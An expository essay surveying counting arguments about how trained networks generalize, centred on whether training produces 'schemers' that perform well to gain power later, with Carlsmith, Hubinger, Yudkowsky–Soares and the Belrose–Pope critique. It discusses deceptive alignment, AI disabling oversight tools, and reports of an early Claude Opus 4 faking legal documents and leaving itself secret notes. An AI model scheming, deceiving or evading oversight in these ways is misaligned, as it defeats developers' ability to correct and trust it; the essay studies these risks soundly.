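# Counting arguments, parameter volume and simplicity bias: how trained AI systems behave in situations their training never contained

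## What training data leave undecided

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers so that the function reproduces a collection of examples. The examples largely determine how the network behaves on the inputs they contain, but they leave open how it behaves on every other input, including unfamiliar situations in which people may come to rely on it. Writers on AI safety disagree about how worrying this is. Some argue that most functions that fit the examples behave badly on other inputs, so dangerous behavior in new situations is likely. Their critics reply that training does not choose among these functions at random, because it strongly favors simple ones. Both sides accept that a set of examples does not determine a function's behavior on other inputs, which was known long before neural networks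 existed.

### Fitting a function to examples

A function is a rule that assigns an output to each input. For a photo classifier, the input is a grid of pixels and the output is a label. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the output is a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. A neural network computes its function by passing the input through layers of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are its parameters, or weights. The largest networks have trillions of them, according to *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians.

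The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the ones in the training examples. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the parameters by a small step in a direction that lowers the loss. Each step replaces the parameters w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss, ∇L is its slope and η sets the size of the step. Engineers usually estimate the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The starting parameters are also random, so two runs on the same data can end with different parameters.

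Developers test a trained network on examples they held back from training, and the share it gets right is its test accuracy. These examples normally come from the same source as the training examples, so high test accuracy is good evidence that the network will do well on similar inputs. It is much weaker evidence about different kinds of input, which researchers call out of distribution. Night-time photographs, for example, are out of distribution for a network trained only on photographs of streets by day.

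*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) treats training as choosing one function from a family, with one member for each setting of the parameters. Two settings can both do well on the training data and still differ on new data. Which one training returns depends on the method's built-in biases and on chance, such as the random starting point. An *extension* of the training data is a way of behaving on all inputs that agrees with the data on the inputs they contain. Large networks can represent a vast number of extensions. Levine cites a proof that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions.

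An extension includes answers to questions that nobody will ever ask, so it is a matter of *dispositions*, meaning what a system would do in a kind of situation, whether or not the situation ever arises. A vase is fragile even if nobody drops it. Philosophers apply the same idea to minds. On the account in Mumford's *Dispositions* (1998), having a belief involves a tendency to behave in appropriate ways in certain circumstances. Philosophers dispute whether dispositions are real properties in their own right, but this matters little for a network, because once its weights are fixed, it has a definite output, or definite probabilities over outputs, for every input.

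### Counting the functions that fit

Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs. A function assigns one of the k outputs to each input, so there are k^n functions. Observing the correct output at m inputs fixes the function's outputs there and leaves the other n − m free, so k^(n−m) functions fit the observations.

If there are n possible inputs, each with k possible answers, and the training data cover m of them, then k^(n−m) functions fit the data. Fixing the answer to one unseen input leaves n − m − 1 free choices, so k^(n−m−1) of these functions give that answer, whichever answer it is. Exactly 1/k of the fitting functions therefore give each possible answer. More data do not change this for inputs that remain unseen, even after a million observations.

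Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) work through a small case in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19 as a clock's does at 12. Given that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, the task is to predict what 0 goes to. The observations leave the outputs for the other sixteen inputs undecided, so 19^16 functions fit, about 288 quintillion. About 15 quintillion of them give each of the nineteen possible outputs for 0.

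Most people would guess the rule f(x) = x and answer 0. But this cubic fits as well:

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the cubic passes through all three observations. At 0, the cubic gives 9. Because 19 is prime, the product is zero nowhere else, so the two rules disagree on all sixteen unobserved inputs.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the straight line and the cubic each belong to a class of 361 functions, and that exactly one member of each class fits the three observations. The line's class is all the straight lines in this example, and the cubic's is all functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. This answers the objection that the cubic could fit by luck because it is one of 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. Learning theory does recommend choosing from a small class, since a member that fits the data is less likely to fit by accident,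 but these two classes are the same size. The cubic's class looks rigged because its first two terms come from the cubic it is meant to find, but the reader supplies that judgment, since nothing in the observations marks the class as rigged. Preferring low degree would also fail as a general rule, because it goes badly wrong on easily described functions such as "round down to the nearest ten".

### Hume, Goodman and the no-free-lunch theorems

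David Hume raised the problem in 1739, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Bread has nourished us so far, but what justifies expecting the next loaf to do the same? Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs the argument as a dilemma. Logic alone cannot justify the expectation, since nature could change its course without contradiction. Experience cannot justify it either, because any argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Hume concluded that we expect new cases to resemble old ones out of habit.

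In the twentieth century, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the assumption would not be enough even if it were granted. Given some future date, an object is "grue" if someone observes it before that date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the same observations, but they imply different colors for the first emerald dug up after the date. Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is an artificial word with a date hidden in it by pointing out that, for someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" (blue before the date, green otherwise), "green" would be the word that needs a date to define it. Which continuation counts as simple therefore depends on the vocabulary, which complicates the claim that learning favors simple rules.

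The counting argument entered machine learning in the 1990s through the no-free-lunch theorems of David Wolpert and others. Wolpert writes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that if all problems are equally likely, every learning method does equally well on unseen cases. Scientists often choose the method that best predicts held-back data, but choosing the one that predicts it worst does just as well on average over all problems.

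Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the result with oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. After someone tastes six kinds, there are four possibilities for the other two: both are tasty, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. Any prediction about these two kinds is right about both in one of the four cases, right about only one in two cases, and wrong about both in the remaining case.

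How much this proves depends on the assumption that all problems are equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since past cases then carry no information about new ones. They argue that whoever makes the assumption must defend it. Wolpert treats the even distribution as a mathematical tool and denies that the theorems give a reason to adopt it. Even if the objection is right, a weaker claim holds: any method that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well.

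### Inductive bias, prior and posterior

So to do better than chance, a learner must already favor some possibilities before it sees the data. Its *inductive bias* (a neutral term) is whatever makes it favor some extensions over others that fit the data equally well. Without such a bias, it would have no basis for a prediction at 0 in the nineteen-number world.

We can express the bias as a *prior*, the probabilities we give the candidate functions before seeing data. The data turn these into the *posterior*, in which functions that conflict with an observation have probability zero and the rest keep their relative probabilities. If the prior gives every function in the nineteen-number world the same probability, the posterior probability of each answer at 0 is still 1/19.

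Suppose instead that someone spreads half the prior equally over the 361 straight lines and the other half equally over all functions. One line in 361 fits the three observations, compared with one in 6,859 of all functions. After the observations, the half given to lines therefore has nineteen times the weight of the other half, and f(x) = x has a posterior of 95 percent. If the favored half had gone to the rigged class of cubics, the same observations would have put 95 percent on the cubic, and the prediction at 0 would be 9. In both cases the data narrow the 361 favored functions to one, but they give no basis for choosing which 361 to favor.

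Ebtekar and colleagues show that experience alone cannot teach which biases work, because the count applies again one level up. If each whole problem is treated as a single observation, the problems already solved leave every possibility open for the next. In their toy version of evolution, each creature is born with one fixed function and dies the first time it gives a wrong answer. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, every survivor is right about those three numbers. But if the original population contained all functions in equal proportion, no more than one in nineteen survivors will be right on the fourth test. Selection can produce creatures that generalize only if some functions were already more common than others in the first population.

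Real networks often generalize well, so they must have an inductive bias that suits many of the problems people give them. This bias could come from their design, their random starting parameters or SGD itself. One can infer from the count that the bias exists, but not what it favors.

### Arbitrary, unintended and dangerous

People often confuse three complaints about behavior on new inputs. The behavior may be *arbitrary*, meaning that the training data did not determine it and it serves no recognizable purpose. It may be *unintended*, meaning that the designers wanted something else. Or it may be *dangerous*, meaning that it is both competent and harmful.

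Shah and colleagues describe an agent that behaved arbitrarily in one new situation and skillfully did the wrong thing in another. In a simulated 3D world, the agent learned to visit colored spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe the penalties and had been rewarded only for the correct order. Standing still or wandering at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the agent's competence made the outcome worse. People worry about this kind of failure in stronger systems.

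One example of unintended but harmless behavior comes from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Researchers showed it ten worked dialogues about sums with two unknown letters, in which the model asks for the missing values and then answers. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" and, once told, correctly answered 8. The model had learned a rule its designers did not want and followed it competently, but the only effect was an unnecessary question.

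*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) separates "capability misgeneralization", where a system acts incompetently out of distribution, from "goal misgeneralization", where it competently pursues the wrong goal. Giving an agent a better model of how the world responds to its actions should reduce incompetence, but it may make matters worse if the agent has the wrong goal, because the agent then plans better towards that goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly contrasts incompetent agents, which risk only accidents, with capable agents that have a wrong goal and can use their abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. Accidents can also be serious.

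*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on the mix of failures in language models. The researchers generally put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into bias, where the model keeps making the same mistake, and variance, where its answers scatter. On science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted. In one family of models, larger versions were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal, which is a long extrapolation from models released in 2025. Their measure also covers only repeated answers from one finished model. A disposition that results from a network's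 random starting point can stay fixed after training, and repeated questioning would then show no variance.

The count shows only that most extensions are unintended. If f(x) = x is the intended rule in the nineteen-number world, every other one of the 288 quintillion functions that fit the training data is unintended. A function chosen uniformly at random from them all would match the intended rule on fewer than one of the sixteen unseen inputs, on average. But nearly all of these functions are patternless tables of numbers, and a robot that ran on one would be more likely to fall over than to carry out a plan. Concluding that most extensions are dangerous requires a further argument about how many of them are competent as well as wrong.

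Levine concluded in September 2026 that researchers observe which extension training selects after the fact and cannot yet predict it. Some writers have nonetheless tried to estimate in advance how often that extension is dangerous, by counting the goals an AI system could have while still performing well in training.

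## The argument from counting possible models

The best-known count of this kind concerns AI systems that perform well in training in order to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls such a system a *schemer* and asks whether an advanced AI might be one. A schemer is roughly like an embezzler who spends years as an exemplary bookkeeper. In training, it can do exactly what a system with the intended goal would do, so checking them against the training data won't tell them apart. But the schemer is disposed to take power if it gets a safe chance.

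### Carlsmith's strict argument

The argument is about systems that learn from reward. A person or a program scores what the system does, and SGD adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. An episode is roughly the stretch of activity over which training pushes the system to raise its score.

Suppose the developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. Carlsmith lists four kinds of system that would score highly. One values gold coins in the episode, as the developers intended. Another values something that nearly always comes with gold coins. A third values the reward itself. The fourth is the schemer, which values something beyond the episode, such as the number of paperclips there will ever be, and collects coins because doing well in training helps it to get power later. The "strict counting argument" then has four steps:

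1. To score highly without scheming, a system needs a fairly specific goal, closely tied to coins or to reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, whether that is paperclips, staples or happiness.
3. So among the possible systems that score highly, there are more schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith counts only systems that already score highly. Without that restriction, the argument would be like concluding that factories can't build cars because almost every arrangement of car parts fails to be a car. Factories can build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. The strict argument allows for this kind of selection, but its premise is that far more schemers than non-schemers pass it.

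The count is of goals, and Carlsmith admits in a footnote that the space of possible goals is not well defined. For example, wanting paperclips for a thousand years and wanting them for a thousand and one could count as one goal or two. The space also seems to be infinite, so saying that there are more goals of one kind than another requires a measure, a rule for how much weight each part of the space gets. Parameter settings are easier to count, because a computer can represent only finitely many of them. But some goals may correspond to many more settings than others, so the settings that correspond to most goals may still be a minority of all settings.

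### From a majority to a probability

Carlsmith's main doubt is about the fourth step. One could justify it by supposing that SGD is equally likely to produce any of the high-scoring systems, but schemers differ from the others in ways that could affect training. One could also appeal to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing is known to favor one of them. Carlsmith illustrates the problem with this using Bob, who is going out to eat in an area with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and no others. Indifference between restaurants gives Chinese food ten chances in eleven. But Bob may prefer Mexican food, and someone who doesn't know his taste might instead be indifferent between cuisines, which gives Chinese food one chance in two. Similarly, indifference between schemers and non-schemers gives schemers a probability of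 50 percent, while indifference between Carlsmith's four kinds of system gives them 25 percent.

Selection can also overcome a very lopsided count. Carlsmith imagines that there are 2^100 schemers' goals for every other goal, a ratio of about 10^30 to one. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of goals still in play, 100 steps are enough to cancel the advantage, and a very large training run may have more than a million. However, the halving helps only if it removes schemers' goals in particular, and schemers already earn high reward, so something else has to count against them. Carlsmith's main candidate is the extra reasoning a schemer needs to work out why it should cooperate and whether it is safe to stop.

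Carlsmith therefore gives most weight to a looser version, the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be lots of ways for a system to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so unless we have strong reason to think training avoids them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals still matters. A system might also perform well because it wants the lab's staff to get raises, but Carlsmith would not take that idea seriously by default, since it depends on one peculiar goal. He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal", and worries that he finds it persuasive partly because the people around him take scheming seriously.

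### What the 25 percent depends on

Carlsmith first assumes that the system pursues goals coherently and has situational awareness, meaning that it understands what it is and how its developers are training it. He also assumes that scheming is a good strategy for a wide range of goals, which is why so many possible models are schemers. The usual explanation is that a system with a long-term goal performs well so that training won't change the goal, which then survives until the system has power.

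This story could fail in several ways. Training might change the goal anyway. The chance of power might be too small or too distant to justify the wait, especially if the goal is modest. A system that wanted to survive, whatever happened to its other goals, could still have a reason to scheme, but that is a much more specific goal, and the counting argument relies on many different goals leading to scheming. Training may also weaken long-term goals early on, before the system knows enough to hide them, because a system that gives up coins now for paperclips later gets less reward.

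Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a coherently goal-directed, situationally aware system that is somewhat better than humans. He assumes that developers train it with the standard methods of 2023 on varied, lengthy, real-world tasks. A system counts as scheming if it performs well in substantial part to gain power later. Since a schemer needs both goals and awareness, the probability is lower for a system that might lack either. Carlsmith calls the number a gut estimate. Applying the strict argument with anything like the 10^30 ratio would have given him a probability close to 100 percent.

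He also reports that goals that lead to scheming seem very common when he thinks about the space of possible goals, but that when he thinks about any particular system, scheming seems like an oddly specific explanation for why it does well.

### Christs, Luthers and Pascals

Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) reaches a stronger conclusion, that gradient descent will produce schemers by default. Hubinger supposes that developers test a model so thoroughly that it must fully understand what they want to pass. He then borrows an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants humans to follow the Bible and three kinds of people do so perfectly.

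Christ follows the Bible because he wants exactly what God wants, like a model with the developers' goal written into it. Luther wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, so he studies it closely, like a model that has a pointer to what the developers want and works out what that is. Pascal would rather do mathematics but obeys because he fears hell, like a model that has some unrelated long-term goal and cooperates to get through training. All three understand the Bible equally well and behave identically, so perfect behavior in training does not show that a model's goal is what its developers want.

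Hubinger says there is essentially only one Christ, because there is only one way to want exactly what God wants. There are several Luthers, because different pointers can lead to the same instructions, and a huge number of Pascals, because they can care about anything.

So far this resembles Carlsmith's strict argument, but Hubinger uses the count as a first approximation to the length of the program that a model implements. He assumes that training favors short programs. If each extra bit of length halves a program's probability, length can easily matter more than number. For example, a single 100-bit program is about a thousand times as probable as a million 130-bit programs combined. Hubinger therefore goes on to compare the shortest program in each class.

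To do so, Hubinger divides a model into a picture of the world, a method of planning, and a goal. All three classes need much the same picture and method, so the difference in length comes from the goal. A Christ has to contain the developers' whole goal. A Luther needs a pointer to that goal that is right in every test, which may be hard to specify. A duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother has a short pointer, but the pointer fails if the first thing it sees is a human. A Pascal needs only the shortest possible long-term goal, which does not get longer as the developers' wishes get more complicated, so the Pascal is the shortest model when those wishes are complicated enough. Hubinger doubts that real models divide so neatly into three parts, but expects the conclusion to hold for them too.

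The counting argument depends mostly on the assumption that training finds the simplest solution whatever path it takes. Hubinger leans slightly towards this view, but he also argues for the same conclusion without it. Early in training, a model may learn a rough substitute for the intended goal, such as heading for the right-hand side of the screen, where the coins usually are. Correcting the substitute takes many small steps with diminishing benefits, while turning it into a long-term goal may take only one short step. A model that understands its situation then has a reason to pass every test, whatever its long-term goal is. Further training puts little pressure on that goal, because performance no longer depends on it. This second argument concerns the path training takes, but it still needs the premise that almost any long-term goal would give the model this reason.

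Hubinger agrees with Carlsmith that schemers are slower, since they must reason from their own goal to what the developers want. He is less reassured by this, because strong pressure for speed would also make models worse at their work. He cites a translation experiment in which the smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new data.

Hubinger thinks schemers are likely, but he does not know how strongly training favors them. He describes the disadvantage of non-schemers in bits, and says it could be ten or ten thousand. Ten bits would mean odds of about a thousand to one, which he thinks developers might overcome with fairly simple methods. Ten thousand, he thinks, might require a completely different training method. He makes an exception for models that only learn to predict text, because that goal is simple enough for a model to acquire directly. Later training on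 human approval could bring the problem back.

### Many reasons to paint a barn red

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for an even stronger conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and their argument does not require the AI to pretend. In the book's online supplement, they imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to like moving its arm in smooth patterns, getting approving looks, or seeing bright colors. Most likely it would have a mixture of such drives. Any of these could produce a red barn in training, but they would lead to different behavior in a much more intelligent AI with more control over its surroundings.

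The supplement's page *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* applies this argument to chatbots. Many goals could lead an AI to play a friendly role, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that most of them would not have good, "or even survivable", results if the AI pursued them to the limit. They count motives that fit the training behavior, including motives that involve no plan to deceive anyone. For the argument to work, nearly all such motives must turn out badly in a superintelligent AI, and training must not reliably pick one of the exceptions. They conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) quote and criticize this passage in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

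The second premise is harder to support. Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but did not make most of them want as many children as possible. Few people try to donate sperm or eggs, for example. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in life, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly. Selection for an outcome did produce creatures that want other things in the case of evolution, but this is only one case, and the difference in method weakens the comparison.

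Yudkowsky and Soares also point to strange behavior in existing models. An early version of Claude Opus 4 faked legal documents and left secret notes for itself, and ChatGPT encouraged some users' delusions even though it could explain why this was harmful. Barnett and colleagues think these failures are rare and resemble human ones. The examples show that training can produce dispositions nobody intended, but not what share of the possible motives is bad.

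Barnett and colleagues apply the counting step to a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. Many motives could explain the cookies, and perhaps most of the possible ones are not generous, but nobody concludes that the cookies are poisoned. The example works because people already know a lot about what coworkers tend to want. A critic of the book would need comparable knowledge about AI, which Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody has. If neither side has it, the count supports a warning much better than it supports "vanishingly unlikely".

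### How much a simple goal saves

Since a schemer can have any long-term goal, it can have a very simple one. Hubinger's comparison of programs relies on this. Carlsmith prefers to measure simplicity by the number of parameters a network uses, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. A simpler goal would leave more parameters free for earning reward, and he tries to estimate how many.

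He starts with a deliberately generous estimate. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters devotes one percent of them to 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty. Each concept then uses about a million parameters. If a schemer's goal needed only one parameter, the schemer would save 999,999, or about a millionth of the network.

But a schemer also needs to understand honesty, if only to imitate it. It saves only the parameters needed to connect a concept that the network already has to the part that sets its goals. Carlsmith supposes that the network has 2^50 concepts to choose from, about a quadrillion. An efficient code can label each of them with at most 50 bits, so at one parameter per bit, an average goal needs at most 50 more parameters than the simplest, or one twenty-billionth of the network's parameters.

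Saving 50 parameters would hardly affect a network's performance, so Carlsmith finds the simplicity argument less persuasive than the count itself. The saving may still matter for Hubinger's argument, because if training halved a program's probability for each extra bit, 50 bits would change the odds by a factor of about a quadrillion. The disagreement is therefore about how training rewards simplicity as well as how much simplicity there is to gain.

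A schemer might also need extra parameters for its strategic reasoning. Hubinger replies that a model can do this reasoning from scratch each time it runs, which uses computation but doesn't have to make the stored program longer.

Carlsmith raises another problem with the idea that training strongly favors simple goals. If "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training on gold coins should produce a system that pursues that goal, even if hydrogen never came up in training. He finds this hard to believe. One could answer that concepts that matter in training become simpler for the network to use as goals, but this would make the intended goal simpler too.

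### Schemers are not the only large class

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a later restatement of these arguments, gives the count a smaller role. It divides the motives that could earn the highest reward into three groups: seeking reward or something closely tied to it, scheming, and a patchwork of narrow drives and habits that together fit the training tasks. As *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out, systems from all three groups would behave alike in training but could behave very differently afterwards. A system that seeks long-term power might disable the tools people use to oversee it, while one with a patchwork of drives tuned to its training tasks is less likely to carry out an unfamiliar plan.

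In this model, the large number of schemers' goals is one reason to expect scheming over reward-seeking. Simplicity, speed and the habits that a language model picks up from human text also matter. But each drive in a patchwork has to work only in a narrow range of situations, so a great many combinations are possible. Once patchworks are included, schemers are no longer obviously the largest class.

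A commenter on the behavioral selection post argued that counting arguments are invalid unless they account for which solutions neural networks favor before training. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make the related objection that the same style of counting would predict that networks fail on new data in cases where they plainly succeed.

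## The overfitting objection and the dispute over what to count

Belrose and Pope, who both work on machine learning, made this objection in February 2024 in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They apply the form of Carlsmith's strict argument to overfitting. A network overfits when it matches its training examples but does badly on new ones.

1. To do well on new examples, a network must compute a fairly specific function.
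2. A network that overfits can do almost anything on new examples.
3. So among the networks that fit the training data, more overfit than generalize.
4. So, other things being equal, SGD will probably produce a network that overfits.

Networks usually do generalize, so the conclusion is false. Belrose and Pope infer that arguments of this form, including the one about schemers, are unreliable. The parody is realistic, because before deep learning many researchers did expect networks with more parameters than training examples to overfit.

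### An example with sums

Belrose and Pope take their numbers from an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits. Each number ranges from 0 to 9,999, which makes 100 million pairs. The sum ranges from 0 to 19,998, so there are 19,999 possible answers. The training data contained 992 of the pairs. A function that fits the data can give any of the 19,999 answers for each of the other 99,999,008 pairs, so there are 19,999^99,999,008 such functions, or about 10^430,096,561.

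A function picked uniformly at random from these functions would get only about 5,000 of the remaining pairs right, on average. Roughly one in 10^185,000,000 of them would get more than half right, a share that the software Belrose and Pope were using rounded to zero. Yet networks trained on this task generalize to new sums.

The same reasoning implies that wider networks should generalize worse, since they can compute more functions and most of the extra ones are bad. In practice, wider networks usually generalize better, at least when engineers adjust the starting weights and step size to the width. Researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data but do no better than chance on new examples, so an inability to compute the bad functions can't explain this.

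SGD is not equally likely to find every function that fits the training data. This defeats the strict counting argument if the things counted are functions. Carlsmith had already declined to rely on that argument, but Belrose and Pope think his hazy version fails too, since there also seem to be "lots of ways" to overfit. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

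The parody alone can't justify that number, because showing that an argument for scheming is bad doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. Belrose and Pope add some claims about which functions networks favor, but only briefly. In the discussion under the essay, Matthew Barnett agreed that both counting arguments were weak but thought the title and the 0.1 percent estimate were overconfident. He pointed out that training could also reward scheming directly, for example through flaws in the data, and the overfitting parody doesn't address that possibility.

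### Bertrand's chord

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference for the failure of both arguments. The principle seems to work for dice because people make dice so that each face is equally likely to come up. A falling die could in principle stop at any angle, and someone who considered every angle equally likely would expect it to come to rest tilted on an edge or a corner almost every time.

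The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The principle of indifference gives three different answers. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Bertrand's example to AI.

- Choose the two ends at random. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first end. The corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its second end lands on the arc opposite the first. The probability is 1/3.
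- Choose a radius, then a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The sides of the triangle lie half a radius from the center, so the chord is longer than a side if the point is closer than that. The probability is 1/2.
- Choose a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies inside a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

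Each method is uniform over a different quantity. The last two give different answers because most of a circle's area lies far from its center, so choosing a random midpoint tends to give a shorter chord than choosing a random distance from the center. The question has an answer only once somebody specifies how the chord is drawn, so none of the three methods is the correct way to represent ignorance about a chord.

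The post compares this to map projections. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, and a class of AI systems can similarly look large or small depending on whether we spread probability over goals, behaviors or parameter settings.

### What a failed count teaches

Carlsmith replied that people who don't know what will happen still have to give the possibilities some probability. He returned to the example of Bob, whose city has far more Chinese restaurants than any other kind. In this version, the city also has a thousand movie theaters, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and Bob went golfing last week. Someone who had counted the options would have expected him to see a movie. Carlsmith thinks that wrong prediction is little reason to stop giving a substantial probability to Bob eating Chinese food. He likewise thinks it would have been reasonable to take overfitting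 seriously before anyone had evidence about it.

He also asked what the critics would use instead of indifference. If one of a town's thousand residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems natural to give each resident a probability of about one in a thousand. Belrose and Pope do not explain why this is sensible but spreading probability over an AI's possible goals is not.

We would know something about Bob's taste in food if we had watched him pass dozens of Chinese restaurants in another city to reach a Mexican one. The success of neural networks could be similar evidence about SGD, but only if networks that generalize have some property that SGD favors and schemers lack. Carlsmith considers the idea that SGD favors networks that behave similarly in training and afterwards, but a schemer can be said to do this too, since it pursues the same goal throughout. Another candidate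 is simplicity, but people disagree about whether schemers are simple.

Belrose and Pope's parody is weakest in its comparison of overfitting with scheming. An overfitting network fails on held-back examples, so researchers can test whether SGD avoids such networks. A schemer would pass the same test, because scheming involves performing well in order to look good. Networks' success on held-back examples therefore shows that SGD is selective, but not whether it selects against schemers.

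### Whether a goal is a separate part

Belrose and Pope anticipate a defense of the counting argument. The philosopher Michael Huemer would allow us to treat possibilities as equally likely only for variables that explain the others. If an AI has a "goal slot", a component that holds its goal, and a separate engine that pursues whatever the slot contains, then the contents of the slot explain the AI's behavior. On Huemer's view, we could then perhaps treat goals as equally likely, but not behaviors, and the overfitting parody would no longer be a fair comparison because it is about behaviors.

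They call the belief in such explanatory goals *goal realism* and reject it in favor of *goal reductionism*, the view that a goal is a convenient summary of how a system behaves. Belrose later described this part of the essay as "an argument in the alternative", meant for readers who still accept some form of indifference.

One of their reasons is that an engine that could serve any goal would be inefficient, because it would have to store a lot of information that is useless for its current one. Engineers also usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from reusable modules.

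Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit goal inside a system might not govern what the system does. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, and a classifier picks the one it rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. The plans still come from the language model, so the kinds of plans it tends to produce shape the result. If it proposed an enormous number of plans, Belrose and Pope would expect the winner to be a bizarre one that the classifier happens to misjudge, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than a plot to blackmail the hospital's managers.

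The example depends on a planner that only picks from a list. One commenter pointed to AlphaZero, a program that started from random moves and became superhuman at Go by using look-ahead search to improve its own play. This kind of search can make a system behave very differently from how it did at first.

Belrose and Pope take their last example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that natural selection cannot favor frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at small black dots, because where all the small black dots are flies, both kinds snap at the same things. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, reply that there is no precise fact about what the frog is aiming at, and that selection, like SGD, only has to produce the right behavior in the situations a creature or system is likely to meet.

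But a frog that would snap at a lead pellet has a different disposition from a frog that wouldn't, whatever we call their goals. So even if we replace questions about hidden goals with questions about dispositions, as reductionism does, the training data don't settle the answers. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that SGD selects for good behavior only in situations that come up in training. For example, if every photo of a tank is taken by day and every photo without one at night, a network may learn to detect daylight. Belrose answered that the change from training to real use is usually mild and that developers keep retraining on new data. Kokotajlo expected much larger changes once AI systems act on their own, since a real opportunity to seize power would be a new situation.

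Carlsmith also thought reductionism fits people badly. Someone who buys a ticket to New York does so because they want to go there, and can say so. If AI systems come to plan in this way, their goals will explain what they do. Belrose said she and Pope had not meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger complained that his own argument had never been about functions. In the comments, he asked why a learner wouldn't just memorize data points that lie on a straight line, since there seems to be only one way to learn the line but countless ways to memorize the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. His answer is that many programs draw the same line, because one can take the shortest and add any amount of text that the computer ignores.

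Another commenter put this into numbers. Suppose a network works like a one-megabyte program file, which is about 8 million bits. If a lookup table of the training examples takes up half the file, the other 4 million bits can hold anything, so there are about 2^4,000,000 such files. A short rule that takes a thousand bytes, or 8,000 bits, leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so 2^7,992,000 files contain it. Files with the rule therefore outnumber files with the table by a factor of 2^3,992,000, although nearly all the *functions* that fit the data are still bad.

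Counting programs therefore predicts generalization, while counting functions predicts overfitting. The program count favors the shortest rule that fits the training data, whether or not the designers wanted that rule. A rule that is a hundred bytes longer appears in fewer files by a factor of 2^800, so if the unintended rule is shorter by that much, the count favors it over the intended one by the same factor.

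Belrose and Pope also parodied the appeal to simplicity. In their parody, a preference for simplicity ought to favor overfitting, because a network that overfits could do something very simple outside the training data, such as always giving the same answer. As the megabyte file example shows, this argument fails because such a network must also store the training examples, or it would give that answer to them as well. Carlsmith similarly replied that fitting the data and then switching to a different rule does not seem simple.

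The more general version of Hubinger's count gives each program a probability of 2^(−length), where length is in bits. This is the chance of producing the program by flipping a coin for each bit. Belrose replied that this rule is a strong assumption in favor of short programs and has little to do with indifference. She added that gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths.

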